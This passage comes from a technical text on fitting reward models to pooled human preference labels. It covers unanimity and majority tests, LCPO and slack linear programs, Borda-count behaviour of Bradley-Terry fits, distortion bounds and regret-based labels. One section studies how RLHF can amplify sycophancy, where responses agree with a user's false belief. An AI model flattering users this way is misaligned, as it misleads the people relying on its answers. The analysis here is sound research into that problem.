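Ge and colleagues prove the general theorem in a similar way. They start with responses at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority ranks them in that order, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. For the logistic loss, the best fit puts a positive weight on the first feature and none on the second. They then add a near-copy of each response, and shift the copy of (0, 0) by (−ε, δε) for small positive numbers ε and δ. Both groups prefer this shifted copy to the original, but the fit gives it a lower reward. As ε shrinks, the new loss approaches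 four times the old one plus a constant, so the best fit barely changes and still ranks the copy below the original.

The published proof gives the majority group the weights (1, 1), but labellers with those weights would dislike the shift when δ is below 1. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out this slip in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* and describe it as correctable. Weights of (1, t) with t greater than 1/δ produce the intended ranking.

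The linear class always contains rewards that respect unanimity, because any sum of the labellers' weight vectors with positive coefficients gives A a higher reward than B whenever every labeller's reward does. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) justifies such sums with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives them from the axioms of expected utility and a version of the Pareto condition. Conversely, if some direction in feature space increases every labeller's reward, a linear fit increases in all such directions only if its weight vector is a nonzero combination of theirs with no negative coefficients. In the example, the labellers' vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a fit with two negative weights fails this check.

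### A limited budget for reward gaps

Unanimity can fail even with a single labeller if the weights are limited in size. Hollender and Kraiczy consider a labeller with weights (ε, 1) and three responses, T = (1, 0), U = (0, 0) and V = (−δ, δ). If ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the labeller's rewards are 0.5 for T, 0 for U and 0.05 for V, so the right order is T, V, U. The developer minimises the logistic loss over weight vectors of length 1. This class contains a reward that gives the right order, because scaling the labeller's own weights to length 1 doesn't change the order.

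The fitted weights are about (0.998, 0.055). They give T a reward of 0.998, U a reward of 0 and V a reward of −0.094, so the fit ranks U above V. The next table compares the fit with equal weights on both features. Equal weights make U and V tie, and they have a lower total loss than any length-1 vector that ranks V above U.

| Comparison | Loss at the fitted weights | Loss at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
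| T over U | 0.314 | 0.401 |
| T over V | 0.289 | 0.401 |
| V over U | 0.741 | 0.693 |
| Total | 1.344 | 1.495 |

Moving to equal weights would lower the loss on V over U by about 0.05 and raise it on the two comparisons with T by about 0.20. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the length limit as a budget. The logistic loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, even after a pair is in the right order, so the fit uses the limited length where it reduces the loss most. Most of it goes to pairs whose responses differ by a lot, or whose differences point in a common direction. Here T is far from both other responses, while U and V are close together.

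Raising the length limit above about 4.3 fixes this example. The gaps that involve T are then so wide that widening them further gains almost nothing, and the fit ranks V above U. A penalty on large weights has the same effect as a length limit, so a weaker penalty is worth trying when the fit reverses unanimous pairs.

When labellers disagree, the same problem can occur without any explicit limit. If some prefer A and others prefer B, a wide gap between the two rewards in either direction incurs a large loss on the comparisons from the other side. When the disputed pairs cover every direction in feature space, these losses keep the whole weight vector short. The fit must then trade off the unanimous pairs against the disputed ones, which is how the comparison between J and K was outweighed.

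### Larger reward classes

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the fit can fail both tests even when the developer uses a more flexible reward model. Each labeller's reward is still linear in the features, but the developer fits a polynomial in them. For any fixed degree, they construct responses and three labellers for which the best polynomial of that degree fails both tests. The result holds for losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at a tie, including the logistic loss.

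The construction first treats a unanimous pair as a single response and calculates the ideal reward for every response. It then places the other responses so that exactly one polynomial of the permitted degree matches all these rewards. That polynomial decreases in a direction every labeller prefers. Moving the unanimous pair slightly apart in that direction hardly changes the fit, so the fit ranks the pair in the opposite order to the labellers.

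A similar argument works for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For every width of at least two, the best network can violate unanimity when its parameters are restricted by some finite bound. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers of fixed size.

The theorems show that no fixed model size is safe for every dataset, but they don't rule out that enlarging a network helps on a particular one. The polynomial construction uses 4 responses at degree 1 and 112 at degree 10, and the network construction uses 27 at width 2 and 1,683 at width 10. In every case there are too many responses for the class to score each one freely. If the responses were held fixed, a flexible enough polynomial could give each its own reward, and the fit would then respect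 unanimity on those responses. The theorems also don't show how often ordinary data cause a violation.

### More even comparisons

Changing the comparisons can restore unanimity for a linear reward. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for an idealized dataset in which the feature differences point in every direction equally often and all have length 1. The proof assumes that at least two labellers have different directions and that the loss is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below, differentiable and increasing at a tie.

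The proof relies on symmetry. With such even data, each labeller's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to that labeller's vector. At a fixed length, a smaller angle means a smaller loss. If the fit disagrees with a direction that everyone likes, rotating the fitted vector towards that direction can reduce its angle to every labeller's vector and so lower every labeller's loss. The original vector was therefore not the best fit.

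Uniform directions are not enough to ensure that the fit respects unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two nearly opposed labellers of nearly equal weight, in which vertical differences are slightly longer than horizontal ones. The logistic fit falls just outside the range between the labellers and so violates unanimity. The lengths of the differences may vary at random, provided they are bounded and have the same distribution for all directions and labellers.

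A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. In the example with J, K, L and M, this changes the fitted weights to about 2.8 on helpfulness and 1.1 on harmlessness, and the fit passes both tests. The theorem doesn't guarantee this outcome, because the directions in that dataset are still uneven. Evening them out may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new labels. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest using principal component analysis on the normalized differences to find directions that are underrepresented in the data.

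If the original model is correct, normalizing makes it misspecified. Labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model for a linear reward agree more often about large differences than about small ones, and a model that treats all differences as equally long can't reproduce this pattern. Normalizing makes more sense when the frequencies mainly reflect disagreement between groups, as they do in the example.

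The fit can still fail the majority test with perfectly even data. Suppose that 51% of labellers have weights (1, 0) and 49% have weights (0, 1). Only a vector pointing along (1, 0) agrees with the majority in every direction, but the fit lies close to the diagonal between the two groups. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether passing the test is desirable here, because the reward would then jump from one group's view to the other's as the split crossed 50%. I would count a unanimity violation as a defect in any reward model, but a majority violation may be a reasonable compromise.

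### Rules that start from majorities

Ge and colleagues look for aggregation methods that pass both tests. Their simplest change is to replace all the votes on a pair with one label for the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects already take majority votes this way. If some reward ranks every pair as the majority does, the new labels are separable, and scaling up that reward moves the loss towards its minimum. Any reward that fails to match every majority has at least the loss of a tie on some pair, so the fit passes the majority test.

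Any linear rule that uses only the majority preference in each pair can fail the unanimity test. Ge and colleagues prove this with nine responses described by four features. One response is at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and each of the other eight has +1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. Majorities prefer the central response to each of the others, but no linear reward can rank it first. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the weights, which is always less than the largest weight in absolute value, so some other response scores higher. For each response that could score higher, Ge and colleagues find five labellers who produce the same majorities but all prefer the central response to that one. Because the rule uses only the majorities, it gives the same ranking for all these groups, and that ranking contradicts a unanimous preference in at least one of them.

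One solution is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO). A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. The responses eligible for first place are those that some linear reward can rank first while respecting every unanimous preference, and LCPO picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills second place the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continues down the ranking.

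LCPO passes both tests. It also ranks a response first if most labellers do, and keeps a winning response first if a labeller moves it up. It lacks separability, so merging two datasets that each produce the same ranking can produce a different ranking.

Each step of LCPO uses a linear program to check efficiently whether any weight vector satisfies a list of linear inequalities. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses, so ranking 1,000 responses could take about 500,000 programs. LCPO doesn't need complete rankings from labellers, but it does need the majority's choice on each pair and whether that choice was unanimous. The guarantee also assumes that each labeller's ranking comes from some linear reward. Otherwise there may be no weight vector that satisfies all the unanimous preferences, in which case LCPO returns nothing.

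LCPO determines the order of the rewards but not the sizes of the gaps between them. For J, K, L and M, it gives the majority's order. The linear program that Ge and colleagues use to recover weights only requires consecutive rewards to differ by at least 1, and weights of (20, 0) satisfy it. The rewards are then 80 for M, 20 for L, 1 for K and 0 for J. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards imply that a labeller would almost certainly prefer L to K, but a third of them don't. A developer who wants to train a policy on these rewards would have to set the gaps by some other method.

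Minimizing the number of disagreements with labellers' choices (the 0-1 loss from the previous section) passes the majority test and is separable. Ge and colleagues call this rule linear Kemeny and show that it can violate unanimity. In their example, all six labellers agree on one pair, and five of the six agree on how to order each of several groups of three responses. No linear reward can satisfy all these preferences. Reversing the unanimous pair adds six disagreements, while reversing a group of three adds twelve, so the rule reverses the unanimous pair.

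### Linear programs with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that a linear reward can satisfy the tests. They give each response c in the dataset the reward

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c,

where x_c is the response's feature vector and ε_c is an adjustment, or slack, for that response alone. With enough slack, any ranking is possible. Their linear programs look for the smallest total slack, the sum of |ε_c|, that puts the required pairs in the right order with a margin of at least η. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise larger weights could meet the margin without slack.

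The three programs differ in which pairs they constrain and in how they treat the linear part.

| Program | What it requires or minimizes | What the reward with slack satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| LP1 | Constrains all unanimous pairs, and all majority pairs if the majorities contain no cycle | Unanimity and majority consistency |
| LP2 | Also keeps most majority constraints when there is a cycle | Both, and a response that beats every other by majority comes first |
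| LP3 | Same constraints as LP2, plus a penalty when the linear part alone misses the margin | Same as LP2 |

When majorities form a cycle, LP2 sorts the responses by how many majority contests they lose and drops the constraints that contradict this order. If everyone prefers A to B, A loses fewer contests than B, so LP2 always keeps the constraint that ranks A above B. Unlike LCPO, LP2 always has a solution, and it requires solving only one linear program instead of many.

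If the optimal slack is zero, some reward in the linear class satisfies all the constraints. Positive slack is harder to interpret, because the margin may be too large. In the four-response example, weights of (1, 0.4) put every pair in the majority's order with a margin of at least 0.07. A developer who asked for a margin of 0.1 would need slack even though a suitable linear reward exists.

The guarantees cover only responses in the dataset, since a new response has no slack of its own. To score new text, the developer must use the linear part θ, which may fail either test. To reduce these failures, LP3 adds a penalty of λ times each pair's shortfall from the margin under θ alone. This penalty is a hinge loss on majority labels, so minimizing it need not minimize the number of pairs that θ misorders. Because the programs use only the majority's choice on each pair, Ge and colleagues' impossibility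 result applies to the linear part.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear parts on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They sampled 500 questions with 2,000 statements and represented each statement by 768 features from a text-embedding model. They repeated the test with fewer features.

| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed, LP3 | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | All constrained pairs reversed, LP3 | All constrained pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry |
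|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 17.5% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| 200 | 8.4% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 24.4% |

With all 768 features, LP3 reverses far fewer pairs than the Bradley-Terry fit, both overall and among unanimous pairs. With 500 or 200 features, LP3 still reverses fewer pairs overall, but the Bradley-Terry fit reverses fewer unanimous ones. A likely reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss uses the vote counts, so a 5–0 vote affects the fit much more than a 3–2 vote, while they count equally in LP3.

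The test counts errors on the same comparisons that the methods fitted, so LP3's large advantage at 768 features shows that it is good at fitting majority choices, but not that it would rank new statements better. Ranking four statements for each of 500 questions takes 1,500 comparisons between neighbors in the ranking, about twice the number of features. Near that ratio, a linear model can often fit even random labels. The Bradley-Terry fit also ran for at most 100 optimization steps, which may account for some of its errors.

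### Who has to agree

One objection to the unanimity test is that large groups almost never agree completely. If each labeller independently prefers A with probability 0.95, five labellers all choose A 77% of the time, but 100 labellers do so only 0.6% of the time. A reward model could then violate unanimity in theory without ever reversing a unanimous pair in its data. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they defend the test as a minimum requirement, since every standard voting rule passes it when any ranking is possible.

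Small panels agree fairly often. The error rates that Nasipuri and colleagues report imply that about a quarter of the constrained pairs in the Habermas Machine data were unanimous among the five participants. A developer can therefore test the fit by collecting several labels for each pair in a sample and counting how many unanimous pairs the fitted reward reverses. Some of these pairs would not be unanimous in a larger group. If 80% of people prefer A, five labellers all choose A about a third of the time. Reversing such a pair is still a mistake if the aim is to follow the majority.

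Hollender and Kraiczy give a stronger reply by treating principles as the voters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model judges which of two responses better follows a written principle. With three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often be better on all three. If a reward model then prefers the other response, no trade-off between the principles can justify the error. The four-response example has this form, with helpfulness getting twice as many votes as harmlessness.

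This reply depends on how well the linear model describes principles. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each principle as a direction in a fixed embedding space, which they call a simplifying assumption. A judge may also apply a principle inconsistently, and then the judge's labels don't follow any single direction.

If the labels record which principle each judgement used, the developer can fit a separate reward for each principle, instead of pooling the labels, and add the results with positive weights. A response with a higher fitted reward on every principle then always has a higher total. The sum therefore cannot penalize helpfulness and harmlessness together when both separate fits reward them, as the pooled fit did for K. The developer has to choose the weights openly, and each separate fit can still be wrong about its own principle.

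## Reading a fit when no single reward explains the labels

Fitting a separate reward for each group or principle requires labels that record who gave them and why. Many datasets record neither, so the developer has to interpret one reward fitted to everyone's labels. Even if each labeller follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled labels usually don't follow one. The fitted reward still has a definite meaning, but it is not the average of the labellers' rewards.

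### Pooling two groups

Suppose half of the labellers are experts and half are beginners, and they compare three explanations of the same topic. The numbers come from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), and the story about explanations is added to make them easier to follow.

| Explanation | Experts' reward | Beginners' reward | Mean reward |
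|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Story | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model for its own rewards. The pooled win rate is the average of the two groups' win rates. The last column gives the best fit when all three pairs are equally common and each explanation has its own free reward.

| Comparison | Experts | Beginners | Pooled | Pooled log-odds | Fitted |
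|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical over story | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | −0.008 | 51.7% |
| Story over mixed | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% | 0.082 | 53.9% |
| Technical over mixed | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% | 0.302 | 55.6% |

Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the first two log-odds would add up to the third, which is 0.302, but they add up to 0.073. Pooling averages probabilities, while the Bradley-Terry model adds log-odds, and the two operations give the same result only in special cases.

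The fitted rewards are about 0.10 for the technical explanation, 0.03 for the story and −0.13 for the mixed response. The fit ranks the technical explanation first, although the story has the highest mean reward and narrowly beats each of the others. A bigger network would not help, because the fit already gives each of the three responses its own unconstrained reward, and no reward model can be more flexible than that.

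### The fit ranks responses by average win rate

The first-order condition explains this order. When each response i has its own reward and all pairs are equally common, setting the derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to r(i) to zero gives

Σ_j p(i, j) = Σ_j σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where p(i, j) is the pooled probability that i beats j. Both sums run over the other responses, but we can add 0.5 to each side to include a comparison of i with itself. The right side is then S(r(i)), where S(t) = Σ_j σ(t − r(j)) is the same increasing function for every response. A response therefore has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher total on the left, that is, a higher average win rate.

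This total is the Borda count. In the example, the average win rates against the other two explanations are 53.6% for technical, 51.1% for story and 45.2% for mixed, the same order as their fitted rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, first connected preference learning to the Borda count. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a labeller's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. They propose learning a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number, which can help detect hidden context.

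A penalty on large rewards, as in the clone example, does not change the order. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from some distribution, the win rate becomes an average that gives more weight to common opponents. Shirali and colleagues prove that the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy follows the same order when the policy class is unrestricted.

The order can therefore change with the responses that labellers see. The technical explanation does better than the story against the mixed one, so comparisons with the mixed one raise its score relative to the story's. If the technical explanation and the story are equally common, the fit ranks the story first when the mixed explanation makes up less than about 3.7% of the draws, and the technical explanation first above that share. Clone-robust weighting, described earlier, makes the ranking less sensitive to near-duplicates,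 but it still ranks by a weighted win rate.

Label noise also affects the ranking. If we halve every reward in the example, labellers choose less consistently, and the story's average win rate rises to 53.4% while the technical explanation's falls to 52.0%. The noisier labels give the right order because smaller reward gaps lie on the steeper, straighter part of σ, where win rates better reflect the size of a gap.

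Shirali and colleagues examined how often the choice of comparisons matters outside constructed examples. They estimated rewards for political groups from their answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the answer options as the responses. Changing how often each option appears could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, it was enough to start from equal frequencies and move 23% of the probability from some options to others (a total variation distance of 0.23). The data are survey answers rather than chatbot responses, and the rewards depend on an assumed choice model, so the results show only that the problem can occur with real disagreements.

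### A perfect fit can have the same problem

A good Bradley-Terry fit doesn't rule out this problem. In another example from the same paper, one third of labellers strongly prefer long summaries, with rewards of 4 for long, 1 for medium and 0 for short. Another third have the opposite preference, with 4 for short and 0 for long. The rest give medium summaries a reward of 1 and long and short ones 0.

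Short and long summaries each have a mean reward of 1.33, while medium summaries have a mean reward of 1. But a medium summary beats a short or long one 50.3% of the time, and short and long summaries beat each other equally often. A Bradley-Terry reward that puts medium 0.013 above the other two reproduces these probabilities exactly. The fit therefore has no error to detect, even though it ranks medium summaries first and they have the lowest mean reward.

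### Why no algorithm can recover the mean reward

Besides Borda counts, the anonymity of the comparisons is an obstacle. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover the mean reward in general from anonymous comparisons, even with only two responses, two equally common types of labeller and the exact win rates. For any algorithm and any error bound, some pair of labeller types makes the summed squared error exceed the bound, even if an added constant doesn't count as an error.

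The proof uses two populations that produce the same data. In the first, every labeller has a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69, in favor of the second response, and so chooses the first response one third of the time. In the second population, the two types have gaps of

log κ and log((κ + 4)/(2κ − 1)),

where κ is a number the proof can make as large as it needs. With κ = 1,000, these gaps are 6.91 and −0.69. The two types choose the first response 0.1% and 66.6% of the time, which again averages to one third. But the mean gap is 3.11 instead of 0.69. With κ = 1,000,000, the mean gap is 6.56 and the win rate is still one third.

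An algorithm given a win rate of one third must return the same answer for all these populations, so it must be badly wrong about at least one. The mean can grow without changing the win rate because σ is nearly flat at large gaps, so a much stronger preference barely changes a labeller's choices.

Sometimes the order of the mean rewards can't be recovered either. Suppose a quarter of labellers favor the first response by a reward gap of 20, while the rest favor the second by 2.08. The first response again wins one third of the time, but its mean reward is now higher by 3.44. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn this ranking from anonymous data under any continuous preference model. Procaccia and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't contradict a 2022 result on mixtures of ranking models, which holds only when there are enough responses to identify the groups.

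Shirali and colleagues argue for the mean of the labellers' rewards as the target because adding a constant to one labeller's rewards, which changes none of that labeller's choices, shouldn't change the group's ranking either. This condition allows ranking responses by a weighted sum of rewards but rules out ranking them by the reward of the least satisfied labeller. Equal weights, which give the mean, are then a natural default, though Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing the weights is a social and political question.

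The size of the reward gaps is harder to defend as a measure of how much people care. Under the Bradley-Terry model, large gaps mean that a labeller answers consistently, which may reflect strong preferences, careful reading, or both. Averaging the rewards gives careful labellers more influence.

### What information about labellers can restore

The least demanding remedy is to record when two labels come from the same person. If m is the mean reward gap for a pair and v is the variance of that gap across labellers, then the pooled win rate is approximately

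σ(m) + ½σ″(m)v.

DPO in effect keeps only the first term. Shirali and colleagues add the second, which they call a first-order correction. They prove that the usual estimators, which minimize an average loss, can't estimate v consistently from anonymous labels. With pairs of labels from the same person, they train a second model to predict how that person's answers to two comparisons are related. Applying this model to a comparison paired with itself shows how much choice probabilities vary between labellers, which gives an estimate of v.

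The correction is approximate and becomes less reliable when disagreements are large. For the technical explanation against the story, m is −0.5 and the true variance is 30.25, which would give an impossible win rate of 125%. Even with exact probabilities, the paper's formula for v underestimates the variance as 4.4, which gives a win rate of 50.5%, close to the true 49.8%. The two errors largely cancel here, but may not in other cases. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of labeller, DPO concentrated on a compromise in the middle, while the corrected version moved towards the two regions with the highest mean reward.

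Exact recovery is possible if labellers of every type judge every pair, with equally common types. The trick is to keep only unanimous judgements. Let Δ_u be the gap between two responses for type u. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, the odds that everyone chooses the first response, given that they agree, are

Π_u σ(Δ_u)/σ(−Δ_u) = exp(Σ_u Δ_u).

These are Bradley-Terry odds for the sum of the gaps, so dividing the fitted gap by the number of types gives the mean gap. When experts and beginners compare the technical explanation with the story, both choose the technical one 0.25% of the time and the story 0.67%. The log-odds of both choosing the technical one rather than the story are −1, and halving them gives the correct mean gap of −0.5.

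The two groups agree on this pair less than 1% of the time, so the method discards over 99% of the judgements. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of direct methods cannot avoid this waste. If there are more than three types, and the loss depends on the responses only through the trained and reference policies, then any loss that leads to the best policy must ignore every judgement with disagreement.

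They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on a public preference dataset, relabelled by three simulated types of labeller who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the mean reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. Training on unanimous labels also raised agreement for DPO, from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get these labels, they sampled new labels for each pair until all three types agreed. That is easy in a simulation, but human labellers would have to answer the same question many times.

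If the types are known, a developer can instead fit a separate reward for each type, as with separate principles, and relabel the data with the average of those rewards. This method uses all the labels and remains consistent when each model is well specified, but it requires training and storing several models, each of which learns from only part of the data.

### How much average utility the fit can lose

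In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a measure of harm to users called distortion, which is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over populations. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that a user prefers one response to another is σ(β × utility difference). They call β the temperature, although a larger β means less noise. It is unrelated to the β in DPO. At β = 5, users choose a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time.

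Some loss is unavoidable. If each user gives one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The proof constructs a population in which a small minority gives one special response a utility of 1 and the others 0. The majority gives the special response 0 and all the others the same tiny utility. With the right group sizes, every pair has a win rate of exactly 50%, so the data can't identify the special response, even though its average utility is 2.5 times as high.

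When the policy can move freely, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about β for large β and at most of order β². Developers usually limit the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially in β. A version of their construction with β = 10 has three responses and a minority of 3 users in 10,000.

| Response | Utility for the majority | Utility for the minority | Average utility | Win rate against the popular response |
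|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.9997 | – |
| Mild | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.027% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.035% |

Suppose the popular response appears in the comparison data 10,000 times as often as each of the others. The average win rates of the mild and niche responses then depend almost entirely on how often each beats the popular one, so the niche response gets the higher fitted reward. Users choose the mild response over the niche one 73% of the time, but that comparison is too rare in the data to change the order.

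Now suppose the reference policy produces the mild and niche responses equally often, and the popular one with vanishingly small probability. A KL limit of log 2 lets the trained policy put almost all its probability on either the mild or the niche response, but almost none on the popular one. RLHF chooses the niche response, whose average utility is about 1/330 that of the mild one.

The example depends on a severe mismatch between the responses that labellers compare and those the policy can produce. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two distributions match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this for RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the learned rewards within set limits. In what the paper calls a representative regime, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the log of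 the ratio between the comparison distribution and the reference policy. When these two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

The two results are compatible, because the second adds clipping and measures the mismatch. In the example with β = 10, if a floor on rewards made the mild and niche responses tie, the policy would be split between them and achieve about half of the best available utility. The reply also gives developers a reason to compare responses that the reference policy produces. It doesn't remove the loss of order β, which comes from information missing from the labels.

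Gölz and colleagues also study Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted policy, without fitting a reward. Nash learning attains the lower bound under any KL limit and any comparison distribution they consider. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't measure how much utility RLHF loses on an ordinary population.

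### Labellers who judge something other than reward

A developer can also misread the fit when all labellers agree, because the developer may be wrong about what the labellers are judging. In robotics and games, labellers often compare short segments of behavior, and developers usually assume that labellers prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge regret, which is how far the behavior falls short of the best possible.

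Suppose a robot is four steps from its goal and each step costs 1. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away. With predictable movement, the regret of a segment is

(best total from the start) − (rewards in the segment + best total from the end).

| Segment | Sum of rewards | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −2 | 0 |
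| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −6 | 4 |

A labeller who compares sums of rewards is indifferent between the segments, but one who compares regret, with Bradley-Terry noise, prefers the first segment 98% of the time.

If the developer fits a summed reward to regret-based labels, the fit can be perfect without recovering the true reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that the developer has learned the optimal advantage function, which gives the expected loss from each action relative to the best one. Here it is 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, while the true reward is −1 for every step. A robot trained on the advantage still goes to the goal, because only the best steps avoid a penalty. The paper examines this as a possible reason the usual assumption works well in practice. But if someone moves the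 goal, the learned penalties will lead the robot to the old location, while a reward of −1 per step would still be correct.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Preferences based on summed rewards may fail when the labels have no noise, when behavior from the same state can last for different lengths of time, or when segments contain a single step. In a grid-world task, the regret model also predicted human preferences better than the summed-reward model and led to better policies. But the regret model assumes that labellers can recognize good behavior, which is less plausible in tasks they don't understand.

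The distinction disappears when segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and have predictable transitions. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, so regret matters more when comparing fragments of a conversation or of an agent's work than when comparing complete responses.

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin et al., 2023) uses the term "annotator misspecification" for wrong assumptions about how annotators choose. It treats each annotator as having an implicit probability distribution over responses. If an annotator chooses between two responses in proportion to their probabilities, the Bradley-Terry reward is the log of that distribution. The reward no longer has this interpretation when a developer treats a varied group as one annotator. Suppose one annotator gives two responses probabilities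 of 0.80 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01 and 0.04. On average, the first response is about 16 times as probable as the second. But one annotator chooses it 98.8% of the time and the other 20%, so the pooled odds in its favor are only about 1.5 to 1.

### A fitted gap with the wrong sign

A developer may want to predict from the labels whether a reward model will favor some type of response. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study this by comparing responses that agree with a user's false belief to responses that correct it. Their preference statistic is the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. If the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model and each response's reward is fitted as a separate parameter, the statistic equals the average fitted reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones.

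When the labels don't follow such a model, the two can have opposite signs. In the paper's counterexample, the base policy gives two agreeing responses, with probabilities 10% and 50%, and two correcting ones, with probabilities 30% and 10%. Both responses in each comparison are independent draws from this policy. The table shows the four kinds of mixed comparison, with weights that add up to 100%.

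| Mixed comparison | Weight | Agreeing response wins | Log-odds | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing 1 against correcting 1 | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 39.7% |
| Agreeing 1 against correcting 2 | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50.2% |
| Agreeing 2 against correcting 1 | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47.0% |
| Agreeing 2 against correcting 2 | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 | 57.6% |

The reward model gives correcting responses slightly higher rewards on average, with an average fitted gap of −0.066, even though the average log-odds of +0.316 suggest that it would favor agreement. The fitted rewards are −0.274 and 0.024 for the agreeing responses, and 0.145 and −0.281 for the correcting ones.

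The difference comes from the near-certain win in the last row, whose log-odds of 3.89 outweigh those of the other three rows. The fit depends on win rates rather than log-odds. Adding the first-order conditions for the two agreeing responses cancels the comparison between them, so the fitted and true win rates must have the same average over mixed comparisons. That average is 48.4%. Because the fitted gaps are small and σ is nearly linear near zero, an average just below half means the average fitted gap is slightly negative.

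The average win rate is not a reliable replacement for the statistic, though. Suppose the labels do follow a Bradley-Terry model, every correcting response has a reward of 0, and 90% of agreeing responses have a reward of 2 while the rest have a reward of −20. Agreeing responses then win 79% of their comparisons with correcting responses, but their average reward is −0.2. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any win rate below 100%.

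They also bound how far misspecification can move the fitted gap. If all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and their average absolute difference is ε, then

average fitted gap ≥ statistic − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

In the counterexample, δ is 0.02 and ε is about 0.17, so the last term is about 8.8. The bound guarantees a positive gap only if the statistic exceeds that term, and the statistic is 0.316. The bound is more useful when no comparison is nearly one-sided. If all the probabilities are between 20% and 80% and the average error is 0.02, a statistic above 0.125 is enough.

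## Measuring the misfit and the uncertainty of the estimate

To use a bound like that one, a developer has to know ε, the average error in the fitted probabilities. The average loss doesn't reveal ε, because most of the loss usually comes from noise in the labels. In the three-response example, where the class allows only (θ, −θ, 0), the best fit with equal counts has a loss of 0.651 per comparison, and the true probabilities would give 0.510. The misfit is the excess loss of about 0.14 nats (units of natural logarithm), but the developer can't calculate it because they observe only an estimate of the 0.651 and not the 0.510.

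### Locating the misfit

The developer can estimate the excess loss by fitting the same comparisons with three models, each less restricted than the one before.

| Model | Free parameters | Average loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The reward class | 1 | 0.651 |
| A separate score for each response | 2 | 0.510 |
| A separate probability for each pair | 3 | 0.510 |

If the loss drops when the reward class is replaced by a separate score for each item, the class is too small. If it drops further when those scores are replaced by a separate probability for each pair, no Bradley-Terry reward fits. Here all the excess loss comes from the class, and it is spread unevenly over the pairs, with 0.232 nats on A against C, 0.188 on B against C and 0.002 on B against A.

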